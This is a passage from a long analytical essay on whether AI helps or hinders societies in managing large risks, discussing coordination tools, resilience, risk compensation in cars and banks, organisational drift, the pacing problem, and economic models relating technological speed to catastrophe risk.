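AI may also help less directly, by reducing the effort that good judgement takes. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine an AI system that updates a database whenever new information arrives and flags the parts of a strategy that may need rethinking. A health ministry that reviews its pandemic plan every few years could use such a system to find out within days that a new study had undermined one of the plan's assumptions.

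### Agreeing what to do

Governments that agree about a danger may still fail to act because each would rather the others made the sacrifices, or doubts that they will keep their word. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI negotiating systems could help by examining far more possible agreements than diplomats have time for, predicting how different coalitions would react to each, and working with confidential information that neither side wants to show the other.

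Their proposal for arms control is more specific. A country may refuse inspections because foreign inspectors could learn military secrets unrelated to the treaty. An AI inspector could in principle look at everything, report only whether the country was complying, and then be erased. But both sides would have to trust the inspector's software, and each would have a strong motive to tamper with it.

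Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that a small group could use the same tools to coordinate a seizure of power. Tools that make promises binding would also make threats binding, which could start a race to extort rivals, and a society might permanently commit itself to a choice it later regrets. Reaching agreement is also the step in managing danger with the least evidence behind it, because neither contests nor real-world use have yet tested whether AI helps hostile governments reach lasting agreements.

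### Responding

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) focus on what a society can do once a dangerous AI capability has spread. They think controlling who develops AI will become less practical as development gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

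Bernardi and colleagues divide responses to AI risks into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training employees to recognise the emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which designs work. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. They call a society resilient if it can do this well.

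In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also emphasise resilience. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly, and they oppose broad restrictions on which models companies may release. They favour ordinary policies such as paying people to report security flaws, tracking dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. An attacker who learns from an AI model how to make a pathogen still has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text, and each step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

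AI could make some of these checks more effective. According to The Intelligence Curse, DNA companies currently screen orders voluntarily and look mostly for known pathogens, whereas an AI model might estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. The paper calls for many such defences, though none would be perfect. If each of three checks stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same AI model and share its blind spots, as many as one in ten could get through.

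### Automated driving

Self-driving cars could make each mile safer, but cheap rides could also lead people to travel more. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the taxis replaced human drivers and total mileage stayed the same, injuries would fall. Mileage would have to rise fivefold before injuries returned to their old level.

The same article describes a different kind of problem. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. One person misreading a closure reveals little about other drivers, whereas cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, and hundreds could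 mishandle the same rare situation in an evening. A software update can also correct the fault in every car, while human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

An average crash rate measures everyday accidents well, because a fleet has enough of them to count. It gives much less information about a fault that appears once in a billion miles and affects every car at once. Similarly, a bank regulator that replaced thousands of inspectors' judgements with one AI system might make fewer mistakes in a normal year but miss the same weakness at every bank.

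### Warnings that nobody can act on

A better warning does little good if the people who receive it can't respond. Suppose a public health agency notices 60% of serious outbreaks early and acts in time on 30% of those, so it contains 18% overall. If AI raises the share it notices to 90%, the agency contains 27%. If it instead acted in time on twice as many of the outbreaks it already notices, it would contain 36%.

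Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, illustrates that accurate forecasts provide only some protection. Slides from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, show that four days before landfall the official forecast placed a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with an error of only 11 nautical miles (20 km). Google DeepMind's model was at least as accurate. According to Google DeepMind, the model helped the Hurricane Center issue a warning that gave local teams time to prepare. Such teams can move people and supplies in a few days, but a forecast can't strengthen a roof. This may help explain Kahn's finding that richer countries lose fewer people to natural disasters.

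Officials need forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Lowry points out that computer models can shift sharply every six or twelve hours, whereas the Hurricane Center's staff adjust their forecasts gradually. They knowingly give up some accuracy because a mayor can't order an evacuation at noon, cancel it at six and order it again at midnight. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had smaller errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions shifted far more.

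Institutions also fail to act on well-known dangers. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They name obstacles including a lack of money and skills, poor communication between sectors and the difficulty of coordinating across countries. Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened the US government's ability to carry out policy. Their own proposals need legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, so they depend on the ability that Kapoor and Narayanan say has been weakened. Many public bodies are also slow to adopt AI.

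Early warnings can't replace the capacity to act, but they can give a slow institution enough time to use the capacity it has. If a city needs 60 hours to evacuate and reliable forecasts come 48 hours before a storm, the evacuation won't finish in time. With an extra day of notice, it will. The benefit is greatest for dangers that can be detected in advance, such as storms, and smallest where the main obstacle is political disagreement. Another year of warning about smoking, for example, would probably have changed little.

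### Attackers with the same tools

AI tools also help people who want to cause harm. A model that can recognise a dangerous DNA sequence could help an attacker design one or find a version that passes screening, and software that finds security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers have an advantage in speed. A criminal can start using a new tool immediately, while a hospital has to approve it, pay for it, train its staff and fit it into existing systems.

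Defenders have advantages too. They can inspect their own systems more closely than outsiders can, and governments can give them access to materials and data that attackers would struggle to obtain. Bernardi and colleagues add that the most capable AI systems tend to be ahead of publicly available ones. Developers could let defenders use the strongest systems first, giving them time to find weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

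How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so they want governments to use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. If the head start is four months and a hospital needs a year to install a new defence, attackers will have eight months to exploit the weakness.

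## The case that efficiency gains are spent on more output and more risk

Sceptics think people and organisations often respond to gains in safety or efficiency by doing more or going faster, which removes some or all of the extra safety. For example, hospital staff who trust new security software to catch every malicious email may open attachments they would once have deleted.

### What drivers do in safer cars

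The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, listed in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules and found no benefit, as Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. There were more accidents, but each one did less harm to the people in the car.

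Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, who can be hurt in any extra accidents. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman concluded that an increase in deaths outside cars had cancelled the benefit to people inside them.

Other economists soon found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct protection from the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

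Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because American states passed them in different years. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis and extended it to 2019. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5–9%. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but most versions of the analysis showed no increase. A few did, including three of the four that gave more weight to populous states, so a small increase in risky driving remains possible.

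The evidence on anti-lock brakes is more mixed. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy a car with good brakes. The experiment tested risk homeostasis, the theory that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their driving to return to it when a car becomes safer. The researchers found six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. This is good evidence that drivers compensate, but they could do so and still keep part of the safety benefit.

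Early US crash records showed that cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. The US road safety agency wanted to know whether faster driving explained the increase. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (2001), Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun and used their number plates to find out which had the brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating in ordinary traffic. The study measured only speed, so it would have missed the inattention seen in Munich.

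Drivers also have to know about a safety device to respond to it. In a telephone survey for the same agency, many people did not know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them. On a closed test course, people who had heard the benefits explained and had practised with the brakes drove faster and waited longer before stopping.

The reward for taking risks matters too. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973. It estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that driver casualties stayed the same on average. A racing driver gains much more from speed than a commuter does. A company that adopts AI is more like the racing driver, because it knows that it has the tool and can earn more by using it to do more.

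### When compensation raises total risk

Suppose a safety device would cut road deaths from 100 to 80 if nobody drove differently. If deaths fall only to 90, drivers have offset half the benefit. If deaths stay at 100, drivers have offset all of it. If deaths rise to 110, the device has made the roads more dangerous.

Peltzman and the Formula One study found that riskier driving fully offset the safety gain, while Crandall and Graham found a partial offset. None of these studies found that safety equipment raised the total number of deaths. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some offset, but those tests used population totals, which can't show how individual drivers behave. The road evidence therefore supports the claim that people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, but gives little support to the stronger claim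 that safety gains lead to more harm overall.

But many AI gains make work faster without making it safer, so there is no safety benefit for people to offset by taking more risks. Total risk then rises in proportion to the amount of activity, even if nobody becomes less careful.

### Why a careful investor may take more risk

Compensation can look like carelessness, but a careful person may choose it deliberately. Consider an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. The investor expects the risky asset to earn μ more each year than the safe one. Its returns have a standard deviation of σ, which measures how widely they vary, and A measures how much the investor dislikes risk. In a standard model from finance, the best share to put into the risky asset is

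share = μ/(Aσ²).

If μ is 4%, A is 4 and σ is 20%, the share is 0.04/(4 × 0.04), or 25%. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio is a quarter of 20%, or 5%.

Now suppose AI improves the investor's predictions enough to halve the variance, σ², which lowers σ to about 14.1%. If the investor changed nothing, the portfolio's standard deviation would fall to 3.5%. But the best share is now 50%, which raises the portfolio's standard deviation to about 7.1%. The investor therefore takes more risk than before the improvement, without making a mistake or becoming more tolerant of risk.

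The investor is better off. The expected extra return doubles from 1% to 2% a year. In the same model, a portfolio's value is its expected extra return minus a risk penalty of A/2 times its variance. The original portfolio is worth as much to the investor as a guaranteed extra return of 0.5% a year. Better prediction raises that value to 0.75% if the share stays at 25%, and to 1% if the share doubles.

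The result is worse if other people bear some of the losses. Suppose the investor is a bank that can absorb losses of up to 10% of its portfolio, and depositors or taxpayers cover the rest. If returns are normally distributed and the safe asset pays no interest, doubling the share raises the chance of a loss above 10% from about 1.4% a year to about 4.5%. If the bank had kept the share at 25%, better prediction would have cut that chance to less than 0.1%. A bank that doesn't pay for its worst losses also has a reason to hold even more of the risky asset than the formula gives.

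The bank may also overestimate its AI system. If the risky asset's standard deviation is still 20%, a 50% share gives the portfolio a standard deviation of 10%. The chance of losing more than 10% in a year is then about 11.5%.

The formula makes compensation especially strong because it assumes that every extra dollar in the risky asset earns the same expected return. In most activities, the gains from taking more risk shrink. A commuter with excellent brakes still has to stop at traffic lights, so driving faster saves little time. A bank that lends more eventually runs out of good borrowers. The example shows that sensible people can respond to better prediction by taking more total risk, but we need data on real banks and firms to learn how many do.

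### How organisations drift towards danger

An organisation can become more dangerous even if nobody in it decides to take more risk. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as taking place inside three limits: the cost beyond which the firm fails, the effort beyond which staff cannot cope, and the point beyond which accidents happen. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both push the work towards the third limit. Workers constantly try small changes, and a shortcut that saves time and causes no visible harm is likely to become normal practice.

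Backup protections make this drift harder to see. If a plant has several safeguards against the same accident, a worker can skip one without any immediate effect. How safe that is depends on whether people elsewhere have skipped the others. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 to separate decisions about equipment, lorry loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. People in different departments and companies had each tried to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined.

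Rasmussen expects workers to use up a wider safety margin in the same way. The system can even end up less safe than before if the new design leaves less room for recovery. For example, suppose a chemical plant installs an automatic controller that lets it run safely at a higher temperature. The operators get used to the higher temperature, and when the controller fails, they have two minutes to react instead of twenty.

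Rasmussen draws on court reports from disasters including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These cases can show how drift leads to an accident, but not how often it does, because courts rarely investigate companies that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift. The explanation is therefore at least coherent, but the strength of the pressures in real companies remains unknown.

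Rasmussen doubts that safety campaigns are a lasting solution, since they work only while they keep countering the pressure to cut costs. The more promising approach is to show workers where the safety limit is and let them practise working near it. AI monitoring could help, for example by warning operators who are about to switch off one safeguard that another is already out of use.

### Systems that always run at capacity

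A related idea, which applies to efficiency as well as safety, is the law of stretched systems: every system always operates at its capacity. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, credit it to Hirschhorn. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, writes that when a technology improves a system, people use the improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". He quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that much of the military equipment was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used it to demand more work, at a faster pace and in more complicated ways.

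Hollnagel (2018) states the law of stretched systems in similar terms and applies it to improvements of any kind. Hollnagel has also described a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. Checking takes time away from producing, and people under pressure tend to check less. An efficiency gain could ease this trade-off by freeing time for checks, but if the law holds, managers will use that time for more output.

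The law generalises from case studies, and it is too strong if taken literally. People in rich countries work far fewer hours a year than they did in 1900, so they have taken part of their productivity gains as free time. The law describes workplaces under pressure from customers, rivals or budgets better than it describes whole societies.

Cook and Rasmussen argue that better management and information systems let hospitals run with fewer empty beds, removing the slack that once absorbed sudden demand. At one large American hospital, a surgical patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One patient there was waiting for a bed in intensive care. A patient in intensive care was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by someone who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to arrive. The hospital stayed this full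 for about five weeks. In another case, staff cancelled an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic because the intensive care bed they had counted on did not become free.

Running a hospital this full can improve its finances by spreading fixed costs over more patients. It also makes accidents more likely and harder to recover from, though it doesn't cause them directly. Cook and Rasmussen warn that hospitals could use up the safety gains from new information technology by gradually accepting thinner safety margins.

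Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why lost slack matters so much. In a simple model, cases arrive at random, one official handles them in turn, and the time each case takes varies widely. If the official is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before a case is started is

wait = ρ/(1−ρ) × the average time to handle one case.

Suppose an official can handle 10 cases a month and receives 8. Each case takes three days on average and the official is busy 80% of the time, so the average wait before work on a case starts is 0.8/0.2 × 3, or 12 days. AI then raises the official's capacity to 13 cases a month, so a case takes about 2.3 days. If the official still receives 8 cases a month, the wait falls to less than four days. But if managers add work until the official is busy 95% of the time, the wait grows to about 44 days. The office then completes over 50%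 more cases than before, but an urgent warning that joins the queue waits more than three times as long.

### More work at one technology company

Early research on generative AI suggests that some workers respond in this way. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week and carried out about forty interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and other roles, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*

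Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. They often did so without being asked, so pressure from managers can't be the whole explanation. Willison (2026) quotes the article's description of people managing several tasks at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, and others ran several AI agents in parallel or returned to long-postponed jobs, partly because they felt they had a "partner".

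People can work longer hours and still give each task less care. Someone who did four tasks in an eight-hour day could give each two hours. If the same person now supervises eight tasks in nine hours, each gets a little under 70 minutes. That may be enough if the AI does the work well and its mistakes are easy to spot. Harvard Business Review's summary of the article warns that the extra load can lead to fatigue, weaker decisions and lower-quality work. It recommends that companies set norms for using AI, such as planned pauses.

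A study of one company can't show how common this is, and staff at a technology company may be unusually keen to experiment. The study also had no control group of similar workers without the tools, so Ranganathan and Ye cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a busy year or a demanding new product. The finding does fit the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, in which finance executives linked AI gains more to new products and customers than to lower costs. The study is good evidence that saved time can turn into more work, but much weaker evidence that the extra work increased risk.

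### How flying grew and became safer

Aviation is the best counterexample to the view that efficiency gains are spent on more risk. Airlines carry many times more passengers than they did in 1970, but far fewer people now die in airliner crashes in a typical year.

Airlines used much of their new technology to expand. Better instruments let them fly in worse weather and land more planes at busy airports, and Woods cites cockpit automation as an example of technology that created new demands on crews. Aviation was stretched like other systems, but the danger of each flight fell faster than the number of flights rose.

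Cook and Rasmussen count American commercial aviation among the high reliability organisations, which keep their safety margins fairly fixed and know accurately how close they are to those margins. They also say that regulators watch such industries closely and that airlines introduce new information technology with great care. A regulator can preserve a safety margin that an airline would prefer to use up. For example, if a new landing system makes each landing ten times safer, the regulator can let an airport double its landings and still cut the total risk by 80%.

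Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, frightens customers and kills crew as well as passengers, so the people taking the risk bear much of the loss. A crash is also impossible to hide, and investigators can recover the flight recorders and publish the cause so that every other airline can correct the same fault.

These conditions hold less well for the largest risks, where the people responsible bear little of the harm and have no long series of smaller disasters to learn from. Cook and Rasmussen point out that only accidents show for certain where the limit of safe operation lies, and that long periods without one encourage organisations to accept thinner safety margins. If a virus laboratory goes thirty years without a leak through luck alone, its managers may still conclude that they can safely run more experiments.

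## The case that faster technological change outruns institutions

Airlines and their regulators had decades to make flying safer, with time to investigate each crash and change the rules before the next generation of aircraft arrived. Some writers fear that AI will take this time away. They see the speed of change as a danger in itself, because laws, norms and safety research don't automatically improve faster when technology does.

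### Why rules arrive late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

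*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that secondary schools might be unable to withdraw language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry then kept using them. Gans recommends funding several approaches to AI at once, so that regulators have an alternative if they discover a serious fault in one.

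Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving law the pacing problem. In 1986 the US Congress let investigators obtain emails without a warrant if the messages had been stored for more than 180 days. Storage was then so expensive that a message left for six months looked abandoned. Twenty years later people kept most of their private correspondence on companies' servers, and the rule was still in the statute. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, which based its rules on each system's purpose. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for models that have no single purpose.

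The same regulatory delay matters more when technology moves faster. Suppose a country's defences always match the dangers of ten years ago. If dangerous capabilities double every ten years, they are twice as strong as the ones the defences were built for. If they double every five years, they are four times as strong, and if they double every two years, 32 times. To keep the gap at a factor of two in the last case, regulators would have to cut their delay from ten years to two.

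The pacing problem is easy to overstate, because many laws don't depend on a particular technology. A company that carelessly injures someone may have to pay damages whether it sells steam boilers or AI systems. But the threat of damages works only if the company could pay them, so it protects poorly against the largest risks.

### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that greatly improve people's lives, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, but it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

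Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crime and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In one of his examples, nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. It was luck that physics made real ones require enriched uranium or plutonium, which few groups can obtain.

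Drawing from the urn faster raises the risk of disaster when safeguards take time to build. Without safeguards, if each ball has a 0.5% chance of being black, a hundred draws carry a 39% chance of disaster whether they take 20 years or 100. But suppose a safeguard that makes black balls harmless will be ready in 20 years. At one draw a year, society makes 20 unprotected draws, with a 10% chance of disaster. At five draws a year, it makes 100, and the chance rises to 39%.

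Bostrom thinks constant worldwide surveillance would be needed if a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people, and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the discovery. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its writer assumes that such discoveries are possible but doubts that surveillance would help. Surveillance on that scale would also be dangerous to build in a hurry, since whoever controlled it could use it against political opponents.

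Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. The harmless draws so far are weak evidence that it doesn't, because a civilisation that had drawn one might not have survived to count its draws, and because future inventions may differ from past ones.

### Why markets pay for capability before defence

In the Giblin Lecture of May 2026, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave an economic reason why safeguards would lag. He treats the chance of extinction as rising with dangerous capability and falling with defensive capacity.

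For engineered pandemics, dangerous capability includes cheap DNA synthesis and software for designing pathogens, while defensive capacity includes fast diagnosis, adaptable vaccines and secure laboratories. Leigh describes how researchers ordered DNA fragments and assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, in about six months for around $100,000. Terrorists used biological agents in 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, killing nine people. Leigh believes that the terrorists lacked the ability to kill more, and that AI may now be removing that limit.

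Leigh writes that people are often better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". Suppose an AI company can spend $50 million either on a faster model or on a test that finds dangerous behaviour in any company's models. The faster model would earn $100 million. The test would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but rivals could copy it, and most of the people it protected would never pay for it. A company that wants profit would build the faster model. Governments are also tempted to underinvest in safety, because each country benefits from its neighbours' precautions without paying for them. Future generations can't vote or buy protection, and a minister gets little credit for preventing a disaster.

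A rough comparison suggests that the shortfall could be large. Leigh cites calculations by Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce extinction risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think the figure greatly understates the real effort because it excludes the cost of regulation and money spent mainly on preventing smaller disasters.

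Leigh gives a reason to expect a lag but doesn't measure it. Markets do pay for defence when the buyer gets the benefit, as when a bank buys security software. The incentive problem is worst for protection that helps everyone regardless of who pays. Leigh acknowledges that richer societies have become better at spotting threats such as asteroids.

The argument also depends more on which technologies people develop than on how quickly they develop them. If dangerous capability and defensive capacity both doubled, the danger could rise, fall or stay the same. Speed matters because faster change leaves less time to respond. Leigh notes that governments can act late on many environmental harms and some pandemics and still prevent the worst, but have much less chance of doing so when a catastrophe arrives abruptly.

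### Safety on a fixed timetable

The clearest mathematical version of this worry is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example in which safety policy follows a fixed schedule, and the hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1+t)². If technology grows as (1+t)^k, the hazard is (1+t)^(k−2). The total hazard over all future time is 1/(1−k) when k is below 1, and infinite when k is 1 or more.

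| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| k = 1.5 | infinite | zero |

When k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls continuously, but cumulative risk grows without limit. By t = 3 the hazard rate has halved, and people alive then might think their regulators were succeeding, even though cumulative risk has already reached 2, as much as the world with k = 0.5 will ever face. A falling hazard rate therefore does not by itself show that institutions are keeping up.

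In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, where a planner spends more on safety as society gets richer, slow growth is dangerous. With their usual parameters, if technology grows as a power of time, civilisation can survive only if that power is above 5, or below 1 if safety instead improves on a fixed timetable. Their advice about speed therefore depends on whether safety improves with wealth or with time.

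AI can speed up some safety work, but other safety work takes a fixed amount of time. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but a study of whether a drug causes cancer ten years later takes ten years. Elections and ratification delay treaties, and a regulator may need to watch several generations of a product before it knows which faults matter. Assuming a fixed timetable is too pessimistic for work like vaccine design and about right for the other examples.

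*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a harsher case, in which transformative AI runs the world and nobody does anything to reduce extinction risk. In one version, the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it climbs about five times as fast if consumption grows 10% a year instead of 2%. Catastrophe is eventually certain at either rate, but it tends to come sooner with faster growth.

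Trammell and Aschenbrenner find something similar when γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is below 1 and catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster growth can then shorten civilisation's lifespan. For example, a society that stopped growing when its risk of catastrophe was 0.01% a year, and stayed at that risk, would last another 10,000 years on average. If it instead grew until the risk settled at 0.5% a year, it would last about 200 years on average from then on.

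### When inventing is the dangerous part

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk. They write the hazard as

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

Here Ȧ is the amount of new technology developed per year, x is again the consumed share, and δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α determines whether later inventions are more dangerous than earlier ones. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of development.

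If technology advances twice as fast, society spends half as long on each stretch of it. With no safety policy, the result depends only on whether ζ is below, at or above 1:

- If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed raises the hazard by 41% for half the time, so cumulative risk over that stretch falls by 29%.
- If ζ is 1, the hazard doubles for half the time, and cumulative risk doesn't change.
- If ζ is 2, the hazard quadruples for half the time, and cumulative risk doubles.

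If ten independent experiments each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is the same whether scientists run them in one year or over ten. This is the case where ζ is 1, which Jones's models of risky research assume. But ζ would be above 1 if spacing out the experiments let scientists use the results of one to make the next safer, or if a regulator could properly supervise two experiments a year but not ten.

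A planner who responds to the danger changes the result. Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ is above

1 + β/(γ−1).

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, this threshold is 5. Suppose ζ is 2 and the speed of invention doubles. The hazard would quadruple if policy stayed the same, but the planner cuts the consumed share by about 43% while the acceleration lasts, so the hazard rises by only 32%. Society also passes through that stretch of technology in half the time, so cumulative risk over the stretch falls by about a third. Without the planner's response, it would have doubled.

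This result depends on the planner imposing large sacrifices, and few governments would persuade voters to give up 43% of their consumption because research had sped up. The higher threshold also applies only once the planner has started making sacrifices, around 2049 with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's usual numbers. Before then the threshold is 1, as it is with no policy. If ζ is above 1, an acceleration in the 2020s would raise risk even with an ideal planner.

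The threshold also falls as γ rises, to 2 when γ is 3. A higher γ makes each further cut in consumption more painful, so the planner responds less to the extra danger from a burst of speed. This is surprising, because a high γ also makes a rich society more willing to pay for safety in the first place.

The model also favors acceleration by assuming that one sacrifice reduces the danger from every experiment under way, so making each experiment safer takes less sacrifice when many run at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which protects against leaks from any number of laboratories, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy. They offer the model as an illustration and expect that in other plausible models policy would not make acceleration safer.

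### The safest speed

Optimists argue that stopping invention would leave society exposed to the dangers it already has, such as nuclear weapons. Stopping would be safest if invention were the only source of danger, but because of these existing dangers, the safest growth rate in the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is typically above zero.

Suppose the present stage of technology would last a century at today's speed and carries a state risk of 0.1% a year, or 0.10 in total. This total is inversely proportional to speed. Suppose also that ζ is 2, so the total transition risk is proportional to speed. The table shows the sum of the two risks for a small transition risk (0.025 at today's speed) and a large one (0.40).

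| Speed | Total with small transition risk | Total with large transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Half of today's | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Today's | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Twice today's | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Four times today's | 0.13 | 1.63 |

The safest speed is twice today's in one case and half of today's in the other, so the optimists' argument against stopping for ever doesn't settle whether the world should now speed up or slow down. 2PM doesn't account for this when it claims that slowing progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. That would follow only if the current speed were below the safest one, and whether it is depends on quantities that nobody has measured well for AI.

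In the same example, a one-year pause adds 0.001 of state risk. It would be worth taking if safety work during that year cut the later transition risk by more than 0.001, which is 4% of the small transition risk or 0.25% of the large one.

### Why a better technology may deserve a slower start

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that will come to light at an unknown date, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The harm is proportional to how capable the technology is, since an AI system that writes better also writes more convincing disinformation.

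Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and assume that any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm switch first and the others follow as confidence grows.

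They then compare two versions of the new technology, assuming the old one grows 2% a year. If the new technology grows 2.6% a year, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If it grows 3.8% a year, the switch should take almost 60 years, so the technology with the larger productivity gain should spread more slowly.

This happens because the planner discounts future output by 4% a year, so faster growth makes a permanent loss much larger in today's money. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with it costs 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. At 3.8% growth, the same loss costs 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or $500. Getting stuck with a harmful technology is thus about seven times as costly in the faster case, while a short delay gives up only a small share of the value of future output. In the early years the larger productivity gain can still justify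 faster adoption, but later the risk of getting stuck outweighs it.

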